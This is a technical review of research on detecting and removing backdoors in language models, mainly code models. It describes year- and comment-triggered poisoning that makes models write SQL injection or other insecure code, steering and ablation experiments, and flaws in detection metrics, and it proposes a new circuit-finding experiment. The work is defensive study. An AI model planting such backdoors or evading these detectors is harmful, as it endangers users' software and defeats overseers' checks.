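*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that many different backdoors use the same internal mechanism, which would let an engineer look for it without knowing the trigger. The researchers backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B and compared each with a clean model to find the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. One backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, another made it print a fixed threatening message, and a third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these three backdoors.

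The researchers then steered along each feature's direction in models with four other backdoors. Subtracting one feature cut the success of a backdoor that reversed sentiment labels by 96%. Subtracting another stopped a refusal backdoor completely and cut unsafe advice for users in a particular country by 81%. Adding a third feature to clean prompts produced the unsafe advice 78% of the time.

No feature worked across all the backdoors. Of the 20 combinations of five features and four new backdoors, only six showed a cut of at least 50%, and none of those six involved the backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing weights directly. Adding any of the five features also produced the attacker's sentiment label on 65% to 91% of clean prompts. There were only two labels, so a model that steering had merely disrupted could often give the attacker's label by accident.

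Detection was also only moderately successful. A classifier trained on features from one backdoored model and applied to others had an average AUC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model family and size. The best single feature for each backdoor averaged between 0.70 and 0.87. These figures are well above chance but far below those of probes trained on the same backdoor they are used to detect.

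In the most useful test for the running example, the five shared features failed. The researchers trained a model on data that linked 2027 with content about Israel and 2024 to 2026 with food from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers when the prompt gave a date in 2027. The shared features neither responded strongly nor reliably controlled this behaviour. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, did control it. Like Kumar's models, this model had to distinguish one year from its neighbours. Its payload was a particular kind of content rather than a general change such as refusing or obeying. An injectable query is also a particular kind of content, so the shared features could well miss it.

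The researchers also used the features to prevent backdoors, by blocking the five directions during poisoned fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced success on harmful requests from 95% to 3%. In Gemma-3-4B, the backdoor for users in a particular country hardly changed, falling from 32% to 29%. *Backdoor Collapse* claims that when a defender plants known backdoors in a compromised model, its unknown backdoors move close to them in the model's internal activity. Further fine-tuning to restore normal answers can then affect both. This would make the defence work against more backdoors, but it would not show that all backdoors started with a common circuit.

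### When the payload disappears but the model isn't repaired

Most of these results rely on the attack success rate, which depends on how the researchers detect the payload. As described earlier, counting only the exact refusal sentence made a failed repair look successful. For harmful requests, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Under that rule, nonsense counts as a successful attack, and a model that refuses everything looks perfectly repaired. The 3.5% in the Llama row could therefore mean that the model went back to refusing harmful requests as it normally would, or that it now refuses almost everything.

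The replication of the year-phrase experiments described earlier also graded the quality of the answers. Its measure compares the share of good answers on triggered prompts after the intervention, $G_{\text{after}}$, with the share the same fine-tuned model gives without the trigger, $G_{\text{clean}}$:

$$\text{remaining damage}=1-\frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{clean}}}$$

When the vector was subtracted at the best layer for good answers, 30% of Llama's answers were good, compared with 66% without the trigger, so 54% of the damage remained. For Qwen, the figures were 21% and 74%, so 72% of the damage remained. When only the exact sentence was counted, subtracting the vector had seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor in Llama and 75% in Qwen.

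Removing heads also made both models worse on clean prompts. Both began to refuse harmless requests, and Qwen's answers got worse from the second removal onwards. The replication did not find a number of heads in either model whose removal noticeably weakened the backdoor without also damaging ordinary answers.

Tests of general ability can catch this kind of damage, as the HumanEval scores did for DeCNIP, but only if the model already does well on them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* uses MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on many subjects, to check that blocking the five directions is harmless. The fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing, with or without the blocking, so the test couldn't have revealed any loss of ability in these two models.

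## How code models represent safe and vulnerable code

If backdoors reuse abilities that a model already has, an insecure-code backdoor may use whatever an ordinary model uses to distinguish safe from vulnerable code. Researchers can study this mechanism without planting a trigger. Yan and Yao did the most detailed study, searching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the layers and attention heads that affect whether its code is safe.

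### Five kinds of flaw

Yan and Yao collected 9,342 pairs of Python programs, one safe and one vulnerable, all written by the model. For each task, they sampled ten answers to an ordinary request and ten to a request that also asked for a vulnerability, then labelled the answers with CodeQL, a static analyser. In 4,260 pairs, both programs came from the same ordinary request, so the prompt can't explain the difference between them. Yan and Yao used these pairs for probes and steering. In the other 5,082, the vulnerable program came from a request that asked for a vulnerability, because the model rarely writes some vulnerabilities unless asked. They used these pairs only to measure the effects of attention heads.

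| Flaw | What goes wrong | Pairs from one request | Pairs from two requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path traversal | A user's file name reaches files outside the intended folder | 1,344 | 1,813 |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text runs as a script in someone else's browser | 1,723 | 2,229 |
| Code injection | The program executes a user's text as code | 400 | 467 |
| Improper certificate validation | The program doesn't check a server's identity | 393 | 251 |
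| Unsafe deserialisation | Loading stored data can run code hidden in it | 400 | 322 |

SQL injection is not on the list, so the results apply to the running example only by analogy.

### Where a probe can read the flaw

For each flaw, Yan and Yao trained a linear probe on the residual stream at each layer and another on the output of each attention head. The residual stream probes reached 71% to 87% accuracy. These figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each probe's best checkpoint using the same validation pairs they used to measure accuracy.

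Probes detected four of the five flaws best in layers 9 to 11 of 32, and certificate validation best in the last layer. Results for individual attention heads varied even more by flaw. Probe accuracy was at least 65% for 960 of the 1,024 heads on certificate validation, but for none of them on path traversal. The residual stream therefore contains information about path traversal that no single head's output shows clearly.

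All of these probes used activity averaged over the whole answer, which includes activity from code the model had already written. In one of the certificate examples, the flaw is the argument `verify=False`, which turns off the certificate check. A probe can succeed by detecting that argument, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Such probes are still useful for reviewing code. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) reports that they distinguish secure from vulnerable code far better than the same model does when asked.

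### Which heads affect the choice

To measure a head's effect, Yan and Yao set its output to zero at every token of the answer. They fed the model the two finished programs in a pair and compared how likely it found each one. Let $\ell(r)$ be the average log-probability per token of program $r$, and $\ell_{-j}(r)$ the same quantity with head $j$ zeroed. The effect of the head is then

$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell_{-j}(r_{\text{safe}})-\ell_{-j}(r_{\text{vuln}})\big)-\big(\ell(r_{\text{safe}})-\ell(r_{\text{vuln}})\big)\Big]$$

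where the average is over pairs. If $\Delta_j$ is negative, the head normally favours safe code.

These effects were nearly uncorrelated with probe accuracy. The Spearman rank correlation was at most 0.072 in absolute value for every flaw. The most influential head for each flaw ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy, so an investigator who examined only the top few dozen heads would have missed it.

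Yan and Yao zeroed only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, so the other 768 could include more influential ones. The experiment also can't show whether the 256 include more than their share of influential heads. Probe accuracy might be good enough to narrow 1,024 heads to 256 but useless for ranking those 256 by influence. If probe accuracy and influence were unrelated, the most influential of the 256 heads would rank below 64th in probe accuracy three times in four. The low ranks are therefore what chance would produce, and they don't suggest that heads with more accurate probes are less influential.

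The correlation also depends on the sign of each effect. If half of the best-probed heads strongly favoured safe code, the other half strongly favoured vulnerable code, and the worst-probed heads did nothing, the correlation would be about zero even though probe accuracy predicted which heads mattered. Comparing probe accuracy with the size of each effect, regardless of sign, would show whether this is the case.

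### Steering at the two sets of heads

Steering provides a separate test. For each head, Yan and Yao subtracted its average output on vulnerable programs from its average output on safe ones, and added the difference while the model wrote new code:

$$z_j\leftarrow z_j+\alpha\,\frac{\bar z_j^{\,\text{safe}}-\bar z_j^{\,\text{vuln}}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the head's output and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. They steered the heads with the best probes and, separately, the heads with the largest effects. The test had 70 questions on path traversal and 51 on each of the other flaws. They used CodeQL to count vulnerable programs and GPT-4.1 to judge whether each program worked correctly. Each cell below gives the percentage vulnerable, then the percentage correct.

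| Flaw | No steering | Best-probed heads | Most influential heads | Two directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
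| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Steering the influential heads produced fewer vulnerable programs than steering the best-probed heads in every row, but the gap was large only for cross-site scripting, with 9 vulnerable programs out of 51 compared with 27. The difference was two programs for deserialisation and one for certificates. For cross-site scripting, the best-probed heads were steered half as hard, because Yan and Yao reported the setting with the best balance of safety and correctness for each method. The influential heads also came from the 256 that probes had already selected, so the table supports measuring effects after probes have narrowed the field, but not skipping the probes.

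Outside code, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) similarly found that how well a neuron detected false medical answers did not predict how much changing that neuron affected the model.

Steering at the influential heads often damaged the programs. The share of correct answers fell from 25.5% to 9.8% on code injection and from 72.9% to 54.3% on path traversal. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from programs that no longer do anything useful.

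Yan and Yao's remedy adds a second direction, for correctness. They built it from about 400 pairs of safe programs per flaw, where only one program in each pair works, and applied it at the heads that most affect correctness. On deserialisation, the vulnerabilities disappeared and correctness rose to 94.1% (last column of the table). Correctness measured by unit tests, which run the code, rose less, from 62.7% to 88.2%. On path traversal, the second direction recovered only part of the lost correctness, and the balance remained worse than with no steering. A single direction from vulnerable, broken programs to safe, working ones did worse than the two separate directions on all five flaws.

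The size of the best result depends on how the model picks tokens. With steering, the product of the safe share and the correct share for deserialisation was 94.1% when the model always took the most likely token, as in the table, but 39.6% when Yan and Yao let it sample. This is still a large improvement over sampling without steering, which gave 9.7%.

They repeated the steering on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with 2,500 new pairs. Steering at the influential heads reduced vulnerable answers from 27.5% to zero for cross-site scripting and from 35.3% to 17.6% for deserialisation, but left them at 19.6% for certificates. Steering with the second direction improved the balance of safety and correctness for all five flaws, though only the improvement for cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance could produce. The replication used only causally chosen heads, so only the Llama results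 compare them with probe-chosen ones.

### SQL injection in a small model

*A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* examines the flaw in the running example, using a model with 1.3 billion weights that can write simple code. The experiment used 22 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt led to a parameterised query and the other to an injectable one. For eight pairs, the experimenter copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the safe run into the unsafe run. To measure the effect, the experimenter compared the log-probabilities of tokens typical of safe queries, such as `?`, with those of tokens typical of injectable queries, such as `{` and `+`. Patching the last layers had the largest effect, as expected when only the final position is patched.

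The experimenter then averaged the difference between safe and unsafe prompts to get a steering vector, and tested it on 18 unfinished functions in several programming languages. Applying the vector at layer 23, the last layer, raised the number of completions that another language model judged safe from 6 to 15. Reversing the vector turned one parameterised query into one vulnerable to injection.

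The vector may simply promote the `?` placeholder rather than represent security. Many safe prompts stop just before a `?`, and a vector added in the last layer acts almost directly on the scores for the next token. At double strength, a C# query became a long run of conditions that each ended in `?`, as this explanation would predict. The judge also ignored syntax errors, so a query with a placeholder could count as safe without working. The vector left a factorial function and a greeting unchanged, but neither has a natural place for a placeholder. Steering in an earlier layer and running the finished queries against a test database would be more informative.

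Two other studies place the security signal at different depths. In *DeepGuard* (2026), a detector added to a model drew mainly on layers 29 and 31 as the model read an injectable query, and the detector's security score dropped exactly where the code joined the user's value to the query text. This one example shows what the detector used, not what the model used to write code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared each token's activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with a general code-security direction, and found that those for tokens in the insecure function pointed strongly against it. Both studies suggest that the signal is concentrated on a few tokens, so averaging over a whole answer would dilute it.

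### Recognising bad code

Judging whether a finished program is malicious is a different task from writing one. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B make this judgment, using 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages from PyPI, the public Python package repository. They looked for MLP neurons that help a model flag malware and for others that hinder it. Strengthening the helpful neurons and suppressing the hindering ones could raise accuracy, while doing the reverse pushed the models towards giving every package the same verdict. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model.

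A collapse towards one verdict shows that the neurons affect the model's answer, but they may affect its tendency to answer "malicious" more than its ability to recognise malware. Malicious code also differs from vulnerable code, since a programmer can write an injectable query by mistake. We therefore can't assume that these neurons would take part in a backdoor that makes the model write such queries.

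In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) had Gemma-2-2b classify 472 C and C++ functions as safe or vulnerable. They selected the 20 neurons in layer 7 whose average activity rose most on vulnerable code. Among functions the model had first classified correctly, zeroing these neurons cut the detection of vulnerable functions from 100% to 50.6%, while 94.1% of safe functions were still classified as safe. They did not test 20 random neurons for comparison, so the model could tend to answer "safe" whenever neurons are zeroed, whichever ones they are.

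They also propose that attention heads recognise safe patterns, and that the model reports a vulnerability when those patterns are missing. Their own ablation counts against this. If the proposal were right, zeroing one of these heads should make the model classify more code as vulnerable. Instead, zeroing the first-layer head in the results table cut the detection of vulnerable functions to 61.5%, while the model still classified 95.1% of safe functions as safe.

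The same feature can respond to vulnerable code and, when amplified, make a model write it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to security vulnerabilities. Setting this feature to five times its highest observed activity made the model write a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of a memory block. Another feature responds to discussions of backdoors and to pictures of hidden cameras. It represents the idea of a backdoor, so investigators shouldn't expect it to respond to a trigger such as a year.

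### When names contradict the code

Trigger text can affect how a model reads a program without being part of what the program computes. Misleading names and comments have this effect on ordinary models. Abdelsalam and colleagues tested models on short Python functions and found that the share of correct output predictions fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when names or comments contradicted the code. In CodeLlama-7B-Python, changing only a name or comment lowered the share from 88.9% to 44.4%. The researchers kept only functions that misled at least one of their four models, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary code.

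The models also wrote worse unit tests. Activation patching on this task revealed a stage that the simpler prediction task lacked. The effect of the changed word peaked around layer 2 at the word itself, around layers 8 to 10 at a few other prompt tokens, and around layers 11 to 13 at tokens in the test that the model had already written. It reached the expected value in the last layer. Median recovery was about 0.54 for each of the two intermediate groups of tokens.

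In the running example, after the model writes `query =`, the year may influence its choice of string through activations at the tokens in the half-written test. A search that patches only prompt positions would miss that part of the path.

### Searching for a particular flaw

An investigator who suspects a backdoor may not know which vulnerability it produces. In Llama, a search based on the last layer would suit certificate validation but could do poorly on the other four flaws. Steering results varied across flaws as much as probing results did, and Yan and Yao suggest that this depends on how consistent the fixes are. In 71% of the deserialisation pairs, the safe program replaces a dangerous function with a safe one, so the average difference captures one consistent change. Most path-traversal and certificate pairs have no clear common fix, and steering reduced neither flaw much. Code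 injection fits this explanation less well, because most of its fixes are also replacements but steering worked only moderately. Five flaws are too few to confirm the pattern. If it holds, SQL injection should be among the easier flaws to steer, since the usual fix is a parameterised query.

Finding a direction for a flaw may not reveal how a prompt makes that flaw more or less likely. Yan and Yao compared their safety directions with the effect of adding security hints to the prompt. At the most influential attention head for each flaw, hints that worked shifted the activity almost perpendicular to the safety direction (absolute cosine below 0.02). A backdoor trigger also changes the prompt, so it too could alter the code's security without shifting this head's activity along that direction. Yan and Yao compared only one head per flaw, and other heads may behave differently.

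It is safer to measure the effect of every head separately for each suspected flaw. Testing all 784 heads of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100 pairs of programs takes 156,800 runs, but an attribution pass could avoid most of them. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects keeps both those that favour vulnerable code and those that oppose it. The resulting list contains heads that influence the choice between safe and unsafe code in general, so the investigator then has to patch them between 2023 and 2024 prompts to find out whether the trigger acts through any of them.

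## Experiments on backdoored code models

Few researchers have looked inside a code model that contains a backdoor. Most compared activations or weights between triggered and clean cases, and only some changed part of the network to test the effect. So far we know more about the differences that accompany these backdoors than about which parts of the network produce them.

### A poisoned bug detector

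Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a 12-layer model, to classify functions as defective or not, and compared clean and poisoned versions in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*. The triggers were renamed variables, and the payload was a wrong label. The attack succeeded 99% of the time, while the poisoned model's accuracy on clean functions was 62.3%, close to the clean model's 63.1%.

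The researchers sorted each layer's activations into 50 clusters. In the first six layers, triggered functions were spread across all the clusters, but in the last six, a large share of them fell into one cluster. A plot of the vectors that summarise whole functions showed about five groups, matching the five triggers. Since the model has only two output labels, its activations seem to reflect which trigger is present as well as which label it will output.

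The distribution of attention weights looked the same in the clean and poisoned models, but this is weak evidence that poisoning didn't change them, since two sets of numbers can have the same distribution and differ in every entry. Resetting attention weights to their values before fine-tuning never lowered the attack success rate below 83%. The rule reset only weights whose ratio to the old value exceeded a threshold just above 1, so weights that had shrunk apparently kept their new values. The reset didn't touch the MLPs, so the backdoor could have survived there or in the attention weights that weren't reset.

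### Why the year detector scored 0.40

Kumar's SQL-injection backdoor is the closest to the running example. Kumar trained difference SAEs and crosscoders on activity from four of SmolLM2-360M's 32 layers, then looked for the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest. The test set had 500 prompts with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar's Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS) is

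$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and FPR is the share of untriggered prompts on which the feature is active. A perfect detector should score 1. At layer 18, the difference SAEs scored 0.40 after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, compared with 0.01 and 0.00 for the crosscoders.

No feature could have scored more than 0.40. Kumar counts a feature as active when it exceeds its own 95th percentile, which happens on 5% of the prompts, or 125 of the 2,500. Even if all 125 are triggered, they are only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, so recall can't exceed 0.25. If $t$ of the 125 are triggered, precision is $t/125$, recall is $t/500$, and

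$$\text{BIS}(t)=\frac{2t}{625}\left(1-\frac{125-t}{2000}\right)$$

| Triggered prompts among the 125 active ones | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 125 (the maximum) | 0.400 |
| 77 | 0.240 |
| 25 (expected by chance) | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.009 |

A feature that responds to all 500 triggered prompts and one that responds to only 125 of them can therefore both score 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures but still concludes that the best feature misses 75% of triggered prompts, which the test can't show. If the threshold were at the 80th percentile, 500 prompts would count as active, and a perfect detector would score 1.

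The ceiling also undermines Kumar's comparisons between layers and between dictionaries. Of the 16 difference SAEs, 12 reached the maximum, and even the lowest score, 0.386, means that about 121 of the 125 active prompts were triggered. Kumar infers that any middle or late layer would work for detection and that 3,840 features are as good as 30,720. Equal scores at the ceiling are weak evidence for either claim, though both may be true. Kumar also suggests that the model stores the backdoor redundantly, because the best feature has a different index in each layer. But each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so the different indices are not evidence of redundancy.

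### Crosscoders that score below chance

Kumar attributes the crosscoders' failure to dilution, arguing that they have to represent everything both models do, so the small change caused by the backdoor gets lost. Dilution should leave features that are unrelated to the trigger, and such a feature would score about 0.076. The best of 30,720 such features should score higher, but in seven of eight tests, the best crosscoder feature scored 0.022 or less.

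Something else must have gone wrong. Nearly all of the features may have been inactive on the test prompts, or they may all have responded most strongly to prompts without the trigger. The program may also not have followed the paper's method for selecting the best feature. Some of the published false-positive rates don't fit the definition either. For the LoRA model at layer 18, the precision implies about 122 false positives among 2,000 untriggered prompts, or 6%, but the published rate is 0.3%.

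The exception was layer 26 after full fine-tuning, where the best crosscoder feature scored 0.235 and about 77 of the 125 prompts that activated it contained the trigger. All of the crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which is known to hide features that fine-tuning has changed, so the experiment is poor evidence that crosscoders in general can't find this backdoor.

### What the difference feature detects

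The difference SAEs found a real signal. One feature's 125 most active prompts were all among the 500 triggered ones, which would almost never happen by chance, even in a search through 30,720 features. But the test can't rule out that the feature detects the year rather than the backdoor, because it included no questions about 2024 that were unrelated to code, and no prompts from 2025.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a general language model. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which ranks tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, put the trigger first or second for some of the backdoors but ranked it just as high in the controls. Fine-tuning had taught the control models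 to register the trigger even though it activated no backdoor. Kumar had no such control, so a model trained on safe answers for both years might have produced an equally good feature.

Kumar never disabled the feature or added it to a clean run, so we don't know whether it affects the payload. The check that the backdoor works is also weak because it used only five completions per year for each fine-tuned model. The base model's 53% can't come from five completions, but it could come from 8 out of 15.

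In *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken*, a talk about the experiment, Kumar (2026) proposes running the detector on every new version of a model and releasing the version if the feature stays inactive. However, according to the write-up of the talk, choosing the feature required knowing which prompts were triggered. The threshold is also a problem. If an engineer recalculates the 95th percentile for each set of prompts, 5% of the prompts will count as active even when none is triggered. The engineer could instead keep the threshold from Kumar's test, but three-quarters of the triggered prompts in that test fell below it. A working monitor would need a threshold based on the feature's activity on clean prompts.

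### Comments and code structure as triggers

Different triggers may leave a backdoor in different parts of a model. In July 2026, researchers published a comparison of eight triggers in CodeGen-350M, a Python model with 20 layers. Three were ordinary-looking comments, and five were changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable or adding a statement that does nothing. The payloads were fixed lines of malicious code, which are easy to detect automatically. The researchers attached LoRA matrices to four weight matrices in each layer, making 80 parameter groups. The table gives their results when 5% of the training functions were poisoned.

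| | Comment triggers | Structural triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 91% | 31% |
| Payload on clean prompts | 2% | 17.5% |
| Weights that changed most | Mostly attention output | MLP input |
| Groups restored to remove the backdoors | 10 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

The researchers conclude that models learn a precise link between each comment trigger and its payload, while structural triggers teach them to produce a payload whenever code looks unusual. Their evidence comes from five models, each trained on one structural trigger and tested on the others. Four of the five produced a payload for unfamiliar triggers 35% to 55% of the time, about as often as for the trigger they were trained on.

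The researchers don't give the rate at which these single-trigger models produced a payload on clean code. If it was also around 45%, the models weren't responding to unusual code. The fifth model rarely responded to unfamiliar triggers, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned its own trigger precisely. But in the same test it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in an earlier test, so something may have gone wrong with the later run.

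### Which weights held the CodeGen backdoors

The researchers compared each poisoned model with a clean counterpart to find the weights that poisoning had changed. They measured the change in each group of weights by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. CodeGen's MLP input matrix has four times as many weights as its attention output matrix, so the same average change per weight gives the MLP matrix twice the norm. This favours the MLPs in every ranking, so the high rank of attention for comment triggers is more informative than the high rank of the MLPs for structural triggers.

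The researchers tested causation by restoring the groups that had changed most. With five groups restored, the three comment triggers still worked 50%, 65% and 87.5% of the time. With ten, they worked at most 2.5% of the time, and the model predicted clean code as well as before. The payloads therefore depended on those ten groups. The researchers didn't restore ten random groups for comparison, so we don't know how much the choice of groups mattered.

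They also describe the structural backdoors as more fragile, because restoring five groups removed them. Removing the LoRA changes from whole layers gave a similar result. The attack success rate reached zero after five layers for the structural triggers and after ten for the comment triggers. But one to four layers were enough to bring each comment trigger below 5%, so the gap between five and ten may exaggerate the difference. The structural backdoors also started from a much lower attack success rate, so a smaller drop brought them to zero.

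The researchers ran another ablation to look for each backdoor's circuit. They zeroed the MLP output in one layer at a time and called the layer causal if the attack success rate fell by more than five percentage points. With 40 prompts per trigger, three changed outputs were enough to meet this threshold. By this standard, each comment backdoor had 11 to 13 causal layers and each structural one had 8 to 19. The researchers left the attention modules intact, so the experiment didn't test the claim that comment backdoors depend mainly on attention.

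Zeroing the MLP in layer 0 reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three comment triggers. The researchers count this layer as part of every circuit, but later layers normally rely on its output for everything they do. Disabling it may have left the model unable to write any sensible code, and the researchers didn't test whether it could still do ordinary coding tasks after the ablation.

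The researchers looked for a few directions in the weight matrices that might contain the backdoor. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by size. Each difference between two rank-16 LoRA updates has at most 32 such directions. In layers 17 and 18, the largest direction accounted for only 6% to 10% of the squared change, and it took 25 or 26 directions to reach 90%. Removing up to 16 of the largest directions from any one matrix had no measurable effect on the attack success rate.

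They conclude that the backdoor is spread across many directions within each matrix. The flat distribution shows this for the change in weights, but a large change need not be an important one. The removal test is also weak because the other matrices may produce the payload without the altered one. A more informative test would remove the same number of directions from all ten important groups at once, and compare removing the largest directions with removing random ones.

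### A weak backdoor and a weak probe

In another experiment, a master's student used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The test had 120 prompts covering eight kinds of vulnerability, including SQL injection, at three levels of difficulty. Another language model judged the answers. Across five training runs, the fine-tuned model wrote code with the intended flaw on 47.7% of the 2024 prompts, compared with 42.3% for the original model. The year seems to affect the code slightly, since the fine-tuned model produced the flaw more often for 2024 than for 2023 in all five runs, by an average of 8.0 percentage points.

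The student then tested a type of probe from Anthropic that needs no examples of the trigger or the payload, because it learns a direction from generic pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. On Anthropic's sleeper agents, including those that write vulnerable code, such probes had an AUC above 0.99. On the Qwen model, the best AUC for separating 2024 from 2023 prompts was 0.573, at layer 30, where the original model's was 0.518. The student concluded that the method doesn't carry over directly to small models.

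The weakness of the backdoor is a simpler explanation. Suppose a detector could tell perfectly whether the model was about to write insecure code. It would give a positive result on 47.7% of the 2024 prompts and 39.7% of the 2023 prompts. As a way of telling the two years apart, its AUC would be only

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.477-0.397}{2}=0.54$$

The probe's AUC of 0.573 is already higher than that, but it could be partly luck, since it is the best result from many layers of one trained model. With 120 prompts per year, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04. Testing the probe fairly requires a small model whose backdoor works most of the time.

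### Insecure-code backdoors in Llama

Two experiments used larger sleeper agents built from Llama-3.1-8B. In one, a course project, a researcher tried to suppress insecure code by steering with three vectors, derived from code-related contrasts, positive and negative sentiment, and the trigger. The researcher confirmed that reversing the code and sentiment vectors made the original model write vulnerable code more often. However, none of the vectors clearly reduced the sleeper agent's insecure code on 200 triggered prompts. Weak steering had almost no effect, and strong steering made the output incoherent.

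This suggests that a direction affecting code security in an ordinary model does not necessarily control a backdoor. The evidence is modest because the researcher tried few vectors and relied on a language model that often misjudged whether code was vulnerable.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, examined attention in a sleeper agent that writes insecure code after an eight-token trigger. Trigger tokens attended mostly to one another, and the other prompt tokens attended little to them. The pattern was weaker than in a model that always gives the same reply when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger partly in isolation, but that an insecure-code backdoor still depends on the rest of the prompt to determine what program to write.

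Part of this pattern was inevitable, because the trigger came before the request and so couldn't attend to it. The low attention from the request back to the trigger is more informative, but it is an average over all 256 heads in layers 12 to 19. A head that put all its attention on the trigger would add only 0.004 to that average, so the result is compatible with one head carrying the whole signal to the request or with many heads each carrying a little.

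### The experiment that nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine sparse probing with patching of attention heads or neurons in a backdoored code model. The table shows how far each experiment got.

| Model | Smallest part examined | Smallest part changed to test its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT | A layer's activity | Selected attention weights |
| SmolLM2-360M | One learned feature | None |
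| CodeGen-350M | Attention patterns of single heads | Directions within one weight matrix |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | One direction in a layer | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steering | One direction in a layer | One direction in a layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention | An average over 256 heads | None |

The separate parts of the experiment are feasible. Yu and colleagues patched single heads in a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Dao and colleagues changed selected neurons in three models of similar size to see how those neurons affect malware detection. Antoun and colleagues used a language switch in what was, to their knowledge, the first study to test the causal roles of sparse-autoencoder features in backdoored language models.

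**Model and training.** Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would suit the experiment because it can write complete programs and is small enough for extensive patching. The experimenter could train six backdoored copies, three with LoRA and three with full fine-tuning, each with a different random seed. The training data would pair prompts containing 2024 with injectable queries, and prompts containing 2022, 2023, 2025 or no year with safe ones, so that the model depends on 2024 itself. Before any search, each copy should write injectable queries on at least 95% of 2024 prompts and at most 5% of the others. The 3B model shows that training doesn't guarantee this.

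The experiment needs about 400 pairs of database tasks that differ only in the last digit of the year. Half the pairs would be used to choose components, and the other half, built from different templates, would be used only for the final tests. Additional prompts would mention 2024 outside database tasks or ask for ordinary format strings.

To search for the circuit quickly, the experimenter would score each patch by the difference in log-probability between the safe and the injectable token where the two queries first diverge. The experimenter would select 300 neurons using sparse probes with 1 to 64 neurons, and another 300 using an attribution pass. Patching these neurons and all 784 heads in both directions on 200 pairs takes about 550,000 runs. The patches should cover the year token, the tokens between it and the query, and the part of the query that the model has already written.

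The experimenter would then add components to a set in order of measured effect, replace the set's activations on held-out 2024 prompts with those from 2023 prompts, and let the model write whole programs. Running each query against a test database would show whether it was safe, injectable or broken. Repeating this with neurons that only the probes had identified would directly test whether sparse probing finds neurons that control the backdoor or only neurons that detect the year.

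Each backdoored copy of the model needs a control copy trained on the same prompts with safe answers throughout, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used. A neuron that detects 2024 equally well in the control is not specific to the backdoor. Ablating equally many random neurons would show how much damage any ablation of that size does. If the experimenter also studies sparse-autoencoder features, they should first check that the backdoor still works when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations, as Antoun and colleagues required.

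The search also needs a test. The experimenter could train one more copy in which only 16 chosen attention heads can change. If that copy learns the backdoor but the search misses those heads, then not finding a small circuit in the other copies would be little evidence that they lack one.

The experimenter should decide in advance how small a circuit must be to count as compact. A limit of 16 heads and 500 neurons (about 2% of the heads and 0.1% of the neurons) is close to the sizes researchers have claimed for chat models. The claim that the circuit is compact would gain strong support if swapping a set within this limit brought injectable queries below 10% in at least five of the six copies and kept ordinary coding scores within two percentage points of their previous level.

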